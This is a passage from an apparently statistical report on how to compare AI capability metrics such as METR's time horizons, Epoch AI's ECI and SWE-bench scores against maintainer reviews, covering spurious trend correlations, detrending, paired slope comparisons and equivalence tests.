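For comparison with the 0.85, Ho and colleagues also tried to predict the horizons from single benchmarks. Only 18 of their 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data, and the median $R^2$ among those was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. Two benchmarks had a negative $R^2$, which can happen when a fitted line predicts new models worse than guessing their average would. One was the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, even though METR's tasks are mostly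 software-based. The combined score predicted the horizons better than most single benchmarks did, and it had about twice as many models in common with METR's data as any benchmark that beat it.

METR's horizons are not among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used in their fit, so the correlation of 0.85 is not between a metric and one of its own inputs. But their models were released over several years of rapid progress, and both metrics rose throughout, so the wide range of dates probably raised this correlation too.

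### Models released close together

A simple way to reduce the influence of time is to compare only models released within a few months of one another. Perlitz and colleagues did something similar, but grouped models by quality instead of date. Benchmarks agreed less on models that were neighbours in the ranking than on the same number of models chosen at random, and the difference grew as the groups got smaller. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues suggest reporting agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, because someone choosing between the best two models needs a different kind of agreement from someone separating good models from bad ones.

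Cybersecurity benchmarks can agree broadly but still rank individual models differently. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a single factor accounts for 95% of the variation in accuracy across tasks and models. Yet two benchmarks that test the scoring of software vulnerabilities rank the same ten models with a tau of only 0.29, and some models move by up to five places. The tau for identifying attackers is 0.24. The benchmarks extract and score answers differently. These differences hardly matter for telling a weak model from a strong one, but they can easily reorder models of similar strength.

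Two metrics that measure the same thing can still correlate weakly in a narrow window if the models in it are too similar for either metric to separate. On WeirdML, the 95% interval is 22 to 62 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 to 54 hours for GPT-5.2, the two best models, so their order could easily be reversed.

Psychologists correct for this with the *reliability* of a measure, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences instead of error. Even if two metrics measure exactly the same thing, random error limits the correlation between them to about $\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$, where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. If these are 0.6 and 0.7 within a six-month window, the limit is 0.65, and an observed correlation of 0.55 would be quite good.

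### How time alone produces a correlation

Yule (1926) gave the classic example of two series that correlate because both trend over time. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages in England and Wales that took place in the Church of England and the standardised death rate had a correlation of 0.95. Both were falling, but nobody thinks that fewer church weddings lowered the death rate. Yule called such results "nonsense-correlations".

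The effect is easy to derive for steady trends. Suppose

$$X = at + e, \qquad Y = bt + u,$$

where $t$ is a model's release date, $a$ and $b$ are growth rates, and $e$ and $u$ are random errors, independent of each other and of time. Let $V$ be the variance of the release dates, and let $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$ be the variances of the errors. The two metrics have only time in common, so their covariance is $abV$. The variance of $X$ is $a^2V + \sigma_e^2$, and that of $Y$ is $b^2V + \sigma_u^2$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives, for positive $a$ and $b$,

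$$r = \frac{abV}{\sqrt{(a^2V+\sigma_e^2)(b^2V+\sigma_u^2)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{a^2V}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma_u^2}{b^2V}\right)}}.$$

If releases fall evenly over $T$ years, then $V = T^2/12$. As $T$ grows, both fractions in the last expression shrink towards zero and $r$ approaches 1. This happens for any positive $a$ and $b$, however different they are.

Metrics A and B from the start of this report grow by $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ doublings per year. We add random errors to each metric, with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

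| Years of releases covered | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.95 |

In every row, A grows twice as fast as B, and a model that is above trend on A is no more likely than any other to be above trend on B. Only the length of the period changes. Two metrics can therefore have a correlation of 0.95 over six years even if they have nothing in common except that newer models do better on both.

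### Removing the trend

To see whether two metrics agree about anything besides release dates, fit a straight line against time to each metric and correlate the residuals, meaning the amounts by which the models lie above or below the lines. The result is the *partial correlation*, which can also be calculated from three ordinary ones:

$$r_{XY\cdot t} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{Xt}\,r_{Yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Xt}^2)(1-r_{Yt}^2)}}.$$

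The partial correlation controlling for release date is zero in the example of A and B, because the errors are independent. For the correlation of 0.92 that follows from Ho and colleagues' result, it depends on how strongly each metric correlates with release date. If both correlations with release date were 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.71, which is still substantial. If both were 0.95, it would be only 0.18. We can't determine from the 0.92 alone which case is closer to the truth.

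With few models, the result of detrending can depend on a single one, as in the WeirdML example. Removing a linear trend from the capability scores and from the logarithms of the horizons lowers the correlation across the five models from 0.97 to 0.90, which would suggest that the metrics agree beyond their shared trend. But one of the five, GPT-4, was only a near match. Without it, the ordinary correlation rises above 0.99 and the detrended one drops to about zero. Four models are far too few to show that the metrics have only a time trend in common, but they do show that a near-perfect correlation can come from the trend alone.

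Removing a straight-line trend is not always enough. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Granger and Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The usual significance test wrongly indicated a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. Random walks drift for long stretches, so two of them often appear to move together, and removing a straight line may not fix this because they rarely drift in one. AI capability may behave partly like a random walk, since developers build each model on what they learned from the last, and a lucky breakthrough benefits every later model.

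Comparing growth rates instead of levels avoids this problem. For each pair of successive models in a series, the gain on each metric is divided by the months between the releases, and the resulting rates are then correlated across the two metrics. Without the division, long gaps between releases would produce large gains on both metrics and reintroduce the effect of time. Gains are much noisier than levels, though, so this test needs more models than most AI datasets have.

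Neither procedure compares the growth rates themselves. Subtracting a fitted line removes them, and a correlation between gains stays the same if every gain on one metric doubles. Two series can agree closely from year to year while their long-run trends differ. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes this point about series in general and illustrates its methods with infant mortality and general mortality in England and Wales from 1838 to 1904. Bad years shared by two such series don't show whether the two death rates are falling at the same speed.

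### Why good measures of level can measure change badly

Suppose someone measures the best model of each of several developers in one January and again in the next, in order to find out which developer improved most. Let the measurements have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same reliability $r_{xx}$ on both occasions, and let $r_{12}$ be the correlation between the developers' scores in the two Januaries. If the errors are independent, the variance of the measured gains is $2\sigma^2(1-r_{12})$, and the part of it that comes from error is $2\sigma^2(1-r_{xx})$. The reliability of the gains is the share that does *not* come from error:

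$$r_{\text{gain}} = 1 - \frac{1-r_{xx}}{1-r_{12}} = \frac{r_{xx}-r_{12}}{1-r_{12}}.$$

With a reliability of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.90 between the two years, this gives 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. The metric ranks the developers very well in either January, but half of the variation in their measured gains is noise, because subtraction cancels most of the lasting differences between developers and leaves the errors of both measurements. If the developers changed places more from year to year, so that $r_{12}$ was 0.50, the same metric would measure their gains with a reliability of 0.90.

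Cronbach and Furby discussed this problem in *How We Should Measure "Change": Or Should We?* (1970) and advised researchers interested in gain scores to frame their question another way.

Their advice applies less strongly to the average gain. If every developer improved by the same amount, the formula would give a reliability of zero because their true gains would not differ, but the average gain could still be measured very precisely. For a frontier trend, the size of the error relative to the total growth matters more. If each measurement has an error of half a doubling, the difference between two has an error of about 0.7 doublings. A horizon that doubles every six months grows by only half a doubling in three months, so comparing two models released three months apart gives almost no information about the growth rate. Over three years the horizon grows by six doublings, and the same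 error matters much less.

### Responsiveness in medicine, revisions in economics

Medical researchers test separately whether a measure can detect change. Kirshner and Guyatt's *A Methodological Framework for Assessing Health Indices* (1985) distinguished questionnaires by their purpose, which may be to tell patients apart, to predict an outcome, or to follow changes in a patient over time. A question that is good for telling patients apart may be bad for following change. For example, asking whether a patient has ever had a heart attack separates patients well, but no treatment can alter the answer.

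COSMIN, an international group that sets standards for choosing health measures, calls the ability to detect change over time *responsiveness* and lists it separately from reliability and validity. One way to test it is to measure the same patients twice with each of two instruments and check whether the changes agree. An AI benchmark on which all recent models score 97% is like the question about heart attacks. The benchmark still separates models from 2022 and 2025 perfectly, so it may correlate well with other metrics over that period, but it can no longer register improvement.

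A similar problem arose with the Penn World Table, a database of national incomes adjusted for differences in prices. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson, Papageorgiou and Subramanian, 2013) compared successive versions and found that their growth rates differed substantially, although they used very similar data and almost the same methods. The differences were greatest for annual growth, for small countries, and for years far from the year of the price comparison.

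Such revisions affect growth rates more than levels. For example, suppose a country's income grows by 2% a year for 30 years, and a new version lowers the starting income by 10% and raises the final one by 10%. The growth rate becomes 2.7%, a third higher. The country's rank by income hardly changes, because the richest countries have incomes dozens of times those of the poorest.

The effect on AI metrics is larger because their periods are shorter. If a horizon doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year. But if the first measurement is too low by a factor of 1.25 and the last is too high by the same factor, the measured increase is 6.25-fold, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months. Both measurements would still look reasonable on a scatter plot covering six years.

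### What agreement in levels does establish

Agreement in levels makes it less likely that either metric is mostly noise. If both metrics also rank models of the same age in the same order, they probably both measure some real property of the models. Someone choosing a model can then use whichever metric is easier to measure. When the orders match, the two metrics also show progress in the same direction, because if each new model beats the last on one metric, it does so on the other.

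A close relationship also lets researchers fill in missing values. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits a line between Anthropic's index and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, with an $R^2$ above 0.99, and uses it to predict horizons for two models before METR had published any for them. Such predictions work best within the range of the earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, the post predicts 40.3 hours, while the longest task in METR's suite at the time was 30 hours. The post notes that METR probably couldn't measure so long a horizon accurately, so the prediction assumes that the line stays straight in a range where this can't be checked.

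### Shared items and shared methods

This check assumes that the metrics are separate. An index correlates with its own inputs even if they measure unrelated things. For example, the average of four uncorrelated benchmarks with equal variance has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, and says that it expects strong correlations because those benchmarks are inputs to the index. The fair test is to refit the index without a given benchmark and then compute the correlation between the two.

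WeirdML needs this treatment because it is an input to both the ECI and Ho and colleagues' fit. It is less clear whether METR's horizons are an input to the current ECI. Epoch's correlation analysis describes every benchmark it covers as an input, and discusses METR's horizons as an example. But Epoch also says that inputs need scores between 0 and 1, and METR's horizons are measured in minutes. Anyone who treats the ECI and METR's horizons as independent should check Epoch's current list of inputs.

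Metrics can also agree because they share a method, which was Campbell and Fiske's main concern. To test for this in AI, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they then estimated how much a shared concept and a shared answer format each raised the correlation. The coefficient for format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model grades the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer raised the correlation.

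Campbell and Fiske also required a measure to correlate less with measures of other things than with other measures of the same thing, which they called discriminant validity. AI capability benchmarks often fail this test. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. In such cases, agreement between two metrics may show only that both follow general ability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) raises this possibility for tests of how persuasive models are, where two methods may agree simply because more capable models do better on both.

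One way to allow for this, which Perlitz and colleagues advise, is to compare a correlation with those that other benchmarks achieve against the same reference, instead of using a fixed threshold. By that standard, the $R^2$ of 0.85 between capability score and horizon is better than the median of 0.62 for single benchmarks, but the gap is small enough that general ability and the passage of time could still explain most of the agreement.

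METR's horizon and Ho and colleagues' capability score are more independent of each other than an index and its inputs are, since they share no test scores and get their measures of task difficulty from different sources. But both use logistic curves, and both rely largely on tasks whose answers a program can check. If models improve faster at such tasks than at work that needs human judgement, both metrics will overstate progress on that work while still agreeing with each other.

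## Measuring two growth rates and testing whether they differ

Growth rates have to come from fitted trend lines, not correlations. To compare two metrics, an analyst takes the models that have scores on both, gives each model one release date, and puts both metrics on the same scale. The analyst then fits a line to each metric against release date and calculates an interval for the difference between the two slopes. The interval is easy to leave out, but it changes the conclusion in the first example below.

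That example compares METR's old and new task suites, which both give horizons in minutes. In January 2026, METR replaced TH1, which had 170 tasks, with TH1.1, which has 228. It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. The announcement gives horizons on both suites for seven models.

| Model | Release date | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
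| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6 November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

Both suites rank the seven models in the same order, and the logarithms of the models' horizons on the two suites have a correlation of 0.99. The suites therefore agree almost perfectly in levels, at least in the loose sense.

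### Fitting the slopes

Let $t_i$ be the release date of model $i$ in years and $y_i$ the base-2 logarithm of its horizon. The least-squares slope, in doublings per year, is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}.$$

For the seven models, TH1 gives 2.10 doublings a year (one every 174 days) and TH1.1 gives 2.65 (one every 138 days). The horizon therefore grows 26% faster on the new suite than on the old one for the same models and dates.

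METR's own doubling times for models released since 2023 are 165 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1. They differ from 174 and 138 days because METR used more models, and the set was slightly different for each suite. METR had re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been so far behind the frontier on release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. The ratio of the two growth rates is again 1.26, so the mismatch in models seems to have had little effect on it. The effect could have been larger, because fitting a different set of models can give a different slope even if the metric is identical.

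It is better to compare slopes than doubling times. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, which is about how much shorter the doubling time became, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%. The two percentages differ more for larger changes, so a 50% shorter doubling time means a 100% higher growth rate. A doubling time also becomes very large when the slope is close to zero, which is a problem in the last example of this section.

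The formula gives most influence to models released far from the average date. An error in the newest model's horizon therefore changes the slope more than the same error in the middle of the series, and the newest models are often the hardest to measure. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit.

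### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

The scatter of the seven models around each line gives a 95% interval for each doubling time. The interval runs from 147 to 212 days on TH1 and from 111 to 181 days on TH1.1. The two intervals overlap between 147 and 181 days, so a reader might conclude that the growth rates are compatible.

That conclusion would be hasty even if the two slope estimates were independent. Suppose they are, and each has a standard error of $s$. Their 95% intervals overlap if the slopes are less than $2 \times 1.96s = 3.92s$ apart. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s = 2.77s$. Slopes between $2.77s$ and $3.92s$ apart therefore differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

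Shared errors make the overlap even less informative. If the slopes have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}.$$

A model that does unusually well for its release date on TH1 will usually do so on TH1.1 too, so it tilts both trend lines in the same direction. Subtracting one slope from the other cancels most of that tilt, but the separate intervals for the two slopes still include it.

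With matched models, a shortcut is to fit one line to the differences, which accounts for the correlation automatically. The slope formula is linear in $y$, so the slope of the differences equals the difference between the two slopes. Fitting a line to the last column of the table above gives a slope of 0.55 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.96, which excludes zero.

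Treating the two slopes as independent would have given a standard error of 0.29 and an interval from about −0.1 to 1.2, which includes zero. For the same seven models, the slopes therefore appear to differ only if the calculation accounts for the pairing.

These intervals assume that each model's departure from the line is independent of the others', and seven models are too few to test this. If departures persist from one model to the next, as they would if capability behaves partly like a random walk, the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

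### Resampling the tasks in pairs

The regression interval uses the scatter among models and doesn't measure how much the result depends on the tasks METR happened to choose. Researchers usually estimate that with a *bootstrap*. They draw thousands of random samples from their own data, with replacement, and repeat the whole analysis on each one. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty.

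For two suites that share tasks, the draws have to be paired:

1. Pool the tasks of both suites and draw from the pool with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all. Draw whole families of similar tasks first, then tasks within them.
2. Estimate every model's horizon on each suite, using the drawn tasks that belong to that suite. A task that belongs to both suites appears the same number of times in both.
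3. Fit the two slopes and record the difference.
4. After several thousand rounds, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded differences.

Drawing separately for each suite could count a difficult task twice in TH1 and omit it from TH1.1, although both suites contain it. The simulated suites would then differ more than the real ones do, and the interval for the difference would be too wide.

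This matters for METR's announcement, which gives separate intervals for the doubling time since 2023, of 129 to 211 days on TH1 and 107 to 161 days on TH1.1. The new estimate of 131 days lies just inside the old interval. METR warns that the change is more surprising than this overlap suggests, because the intervals show how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. In fact, 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1, some of them revised. METR doesn't give an interval for the difference, but its published data would allow a paired bootstrap.

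The meaning of a bootstrap interval also depends on what the bootstrap resamples. METR resamples task families, tasks and runs, so its interval treats the models as fixed. For the growth rate of its index, Epoch AI resamples models and identifies the frontier again in each sample. Its interval shows how much the slope might change if developers had released a somewhat different set of models. If one metric's interval reflects the choice of tasks and the other's reflects the choice of models, their widths are a poor guide to which growth rate is better established.

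### What the two GPT-4 models contribute

The slopes differ because the horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell and those of all five models from 2025 rose, as the last column of the first table shows. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, and that TH1.1 therefore measures a slightly different trend. It attributes only a small share of the changes in horizon to new evaluation software.

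Without the two GPT-4s, the difference almost disappears, and the remaining five models give doubling times of 122 days on TH1 and 118 days on TH1.1. But the 95% interval for the difference between the slopes now runs from −1.2 to 1.4 doublings a year. Five models released within nine months don't determine either slope well enough to show whether the 2025 growth rates on the two suites agree.

METR's other comparisons also depend on the period.

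| Period | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match in the first row is partly due to data shared between the two fits. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it used their TH1 horizons in both fits. These are the earliest models in the series, so they strongly influence the slope. The match is therefore only partly independent evidence that the new suite confirmed the old trend.

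A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, reads too much into the last row in the opposite direction. It says that the new suite confirms a faster trend from 2024 on, which had been speculative when it rested on six data points. The new figure supports fast growth since 2024, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from many of the same tasks and models. The further fall from 109 days to 89 may also be due more to the mix of tasks than to the models.

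More recent figures need the same care. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. This is longer than the 89 days from January, but the two figures don't show whether growth slowed, because the November suite contains much longer tasks and the update includes newer models. The January figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake. The list that Lewis used gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes, compared with 320 in the January table.

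### Testing for equality

The five models from 2025 illustrate a general problem with ordinary significance tests. Such a test assumes that the slopes are equal and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it. When the data are poor, there isn't enough evidence to reject it. If this counted as agreement, comparing two metrics on very few models would be the easiest way to show that they agree.

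An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tries to reject both of the following:

$$b_Y - b_X \le -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_Y - b_X \ge \delta.$$

If the data reject both null hypotheses at the 5% level, the researcher may claim that the slopes are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on one side. Drug regulators use the same idea for generic medicines, usually requiring the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%.

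Take a margin of half a doubling a year, and then a looser one of a whole doubling.

| Models compared | Difference in doublings per year | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.5? | Equivalent within 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.55 | 0.22 to 0.87 | Not shown | Yes |
| Five from 2025 | 0.10 | −0.88 to 1.09 | Not shown | Not shown |

With all seven models, the slopes differ significantly but are equivalent within a margin of one doubling a year, so the difference is probably real and probably smaller than that margin. With only the five models from 2025, the estimated difference is much smaller, but the data can't establish equivalence at either margin.

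The margin has to be chosen before the results are seen, because almost any result can pass with a margin chosen afterwards. Someone who had seen the interval of 0.22 to 0.87 could propose a margin of 0.9 and conclude that the two suites agree. METR's horizons were already public, so the table only illustrates the method. The right margin depends on what the comparison is for. A difference of half a doubling a year changes a projected horizon by a factor of 1.4 after one year and by a factor of 4 after four years.

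A researcher can also check beforehand whether a study could demonstrate equivalence. The standard error of a slope is roughly the scatter around the line, divided by the square root of the number of models and by the standard deviation of their release dates. Covering twice as long a period with the same number of models halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models within the same period reduces it by only about 30%. If the 90% interval would be wider than the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, the study can't demonstrate equivalence even if the two growth rates are identical.

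### Growth rates in different units

Unlike TH1 and TH1.1, the ECI and the time horizon are measured in different units. Comparing their growth rates therefore requires a conversion rate, and the choice of that rate can determine the result.

Suppose the ECI grows by $g_E$ points a year and the horizon by $g_H$ doublings a year, both at constant rates. A conversion rate of $g_E/g_H$ points per doubling then makes the two growth rates match exactly. This would work even for unrelated metrics, such as a town's population and the depth of a lake.

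People usually choose the conversion rate by fitting a line between the two metrics across models, but over a long period this gives nearly the same answer as the cruder method above. Suppose, as in the earlier example of nonsense correlations, that the metrics have nothing but time in common. Let $V$ be the variance of the release dates, and let $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ be the variances of the errors. Predicting the ECI from the logarithm of the horizon gives the first conversion rate below. Predicting in the other direction and inverting the slope gives the second.

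$$k_1 = \frac{g_E}{g_H}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma_H^2/(g_H^2 V)}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{g_E}{g_H}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{g_E^2 V}\right).$$

As the period grows, $V$ grows and both rates approach $g_E/g_H$. A conversion rate estimated from models released over several years is therefore mostly a ratio of the two growth rates. If the growth rates are estimated from the same data, comparing their ratio with the conversion rate tests almost nothing.

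When it launched the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch estimated that the frontier grew by 15.5 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, and its later estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. Dividing by 5 gives about 3.1 and 2.8 doublings a year. METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 is equivalent to 4.1 doublings a year. On these figures, the growth implied by the ECI is a quarter to a third slower than the growth in METR's measured horizons.

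Part of this gap comes from mixing versions of METR's time horizons. Epoch launched the ECI in 2025, before TH1.1 existed, so its figure of 5 points per doubling relates to TH1 horizons. On TH1, METR's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or 3.4 doublings a year. Epoch's 90% interval for the ECI's growth rate is 13 to 18 points a year, or 2.6 to 3.6 doublings at 5 points per doubling. The difference between 3.1 and 3.4 is small compared with that uncertainty.

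The conversion rate is also uncertain. Matching models by name in Epoch's published data gives 26 with both an ECI score and a TH1 horizon. Predicting the ECI from the horizon gives 4.3 points per doubling, and predicting the horizon from the ECI gives 4.8, so the growth rate of 15.5 points a year converts to 3.6 or 3.2 doublings a year. Some of the matches are imperfect. For o3 and GPT-5, for example, Epoch lists the "high" reasoning setting, while METR lists "medium".

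These 26 models date from 2023 to 2025, so most of the relationship between their scores is a shared rise over time. Models released close together would give a better estimate of the conversion rate, because they differ in capability for reasons other than age. Ten of the 26 came out between 16 April and 7 August 2025. Across those ten, the conversion rate is 2.6 points per doubling in one direction and 6.9 in the other, because the correlation between the two metrics is only 0.62. At those rates, the ECI's growth would correspond to between 2.2 and 5.9 doublings a year. METR's 4.1 falls within this range, but so would a growth rate 40% faster or slower.

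Thus the apparently close agreement between the ECI and the time horizon comes largely from the data used to produce the conversion rate. Without their contribution, the two growth rates are still compatible, but the test is weak.

Another option is to estimate the conversion rate from earlier models and apply it unchanged to later ones. This tests whether the ratio of the two metrics' growth rates stayed the same after the earlier period. The test would fail, for instance, if horizons began to double twice as fast while the ECI continued at its old pace. It does not show that the two metrics grew at the same speed in the earlier period, since the conversion guarantees most of that agreement.

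An error in the conversion rate compounds when people use the rate to extrapolate horizons. Over a rise of 20 ECI points, a rate of 5 points per doubling multiplies the horizon by 16, while a rate of 4.3 multiplies it by 25. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes the 5-point rule as a common rule of thumb for the 80% horizon. It also reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's internal index to estimate horizons METR had not yet measured. The chart puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

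Even two figures in "ECI points" may not be comparable. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. These figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so they don't establish that OpenAI sees progress 17% faster than Epoch does. A useful comparison would require calculating both versions for the same models and checking that a point means the same on each before comparing slopes.

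### Automated tests and human reviewers

The third example tests whether a benchmark's growth rate carries over to a more realistic standard, using two metrics that are both percentages. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and an automated grader runs tests on the result. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, also care about style, readability and side effects. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept the AI-written fixes that pass the automated grader.

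METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and covered 95 problems. METR did not tell the reviewers who or what had written each patch. For the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the automated grader, and METR counted the rest as rejected. A small check supported this shortcut, since only 1 of 27 problems had a patch that the grader failed but maintainers would have accepted.

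The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50%.

On this normalised scale, approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7) and rose 9.6 points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5). The difference in level is nine times its standard error, but the difference in slope is less than twice its standard error, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 20 points a year. METR calls the result for levels strong and the result for slopes only suggestive.

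The two results differ in robustness across the study's other analyses. A positive slope gap means the automated scores rose faster.

| Analysis | Level gap in points (standard error) | Slope gap in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that were state of the art on release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Without dividing by 0.68 | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
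| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The level gap is positive and at least four standard errors from zero in every row. The slope gap changes sign in scikit-learn. It also shrinks by more than half in the second row, which leaves out only GPT-5. GPT-5 was one of the later models, and maintainers rejected many of its patches for poor code quality, which pulled down the end of their trend line.

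The standard error of 5.5 doesn't cover this sensitivity to the choice of models, because METR resampled patches and kept the five models fixed. Resampling patches accounts for the pairing between the graders, since each patch has both verdicts. But all five models attempted the same problems, so an awkward problem can affect several patches at once, and the resampling doesn't account for that.

Only the third row changes the scale. Without the division by 0.68, the slope gap is more than three standard errors from zero, and a reader who saw only this version would conclude that the growth rates differ. We can work out the slopes by comparing the two versions. Automated scores rose by about 28 points a year. Approval rates rose by about 12.5 points a year before normalisation and 18 after it, because dividing by 0.68 increases the slope.

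METR has a good reason to normalise, since reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that had already been accepted, and no model should be expected to pass every review. But the 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's intervals don't include the uncertainty in that figure. A rough 95% interval for the true rate is 55% to 81%. Moving the baseline across that range changes the slope gap from about 5 to about 13 points a year.

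Comparing proportional growth avoids the choice of baseline, because dividing a series by a constant doesn't change its proportional growth. Before normalisation, the automated scores averaged about 58% and the approval rates about 23%. Each year's rise was therefore about 49% of the average for the automated grader and 55% for the maintainers, which slightly reverses the slope gap. On the log-odds scale, the grader's slope is steeper again, at roughly 1.1 a year compared with 0.7 for the maintainers. Percentage points are the relevant measure for estimating how many more patches will be usable next year, and by that measure the maintainers' trend is probably slower. The study does not support the claim that it is slower on every reasonable scale.

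METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated grader's verdicts but about 8 minutes based on the maintainers'. METR compared the growth rates using doubling times, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −158 to 2 months. METR says an interval this wide is hard to take seriously.

The absurdity comes partly from using doubling times. The maintainers' horizons for the five models, in order of release, were 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes. In some resamples of such data the slope is nearly zero, so the doubling time runs to many years. Lines fitted to METR's rounded horizons give 2.8 doublings a year for the automated grader and 0.9 for the maintainers. The difference is 1.9, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 4.5, calculated from the scatter of the models. This interval is still far too wide to show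 whether the growth rates differ, but the differences it covers are plausible.

### What five models can show

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* questions whether the same five approval rates rise at all. It compares three descriptions of them: a straight upward line, a single step at the end of 2024, and no change. The author leaves out one model at a time, fits each description to the other four, and predicts the missing rate. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change. The post concludes from this that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

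This is a useful warning about METR's trend line, since a line that predicts worse than a constant is weak support for any growth rate. But the conclusion goes much too far. If the scores are decisive, they also count against the step that the author sees in the data, because the constant predicted better than the step too. And approval of a first attempt on one benchmark can't represent programming ability in general. METR itself says that better prompting might fix many of the problems that reviewers found.

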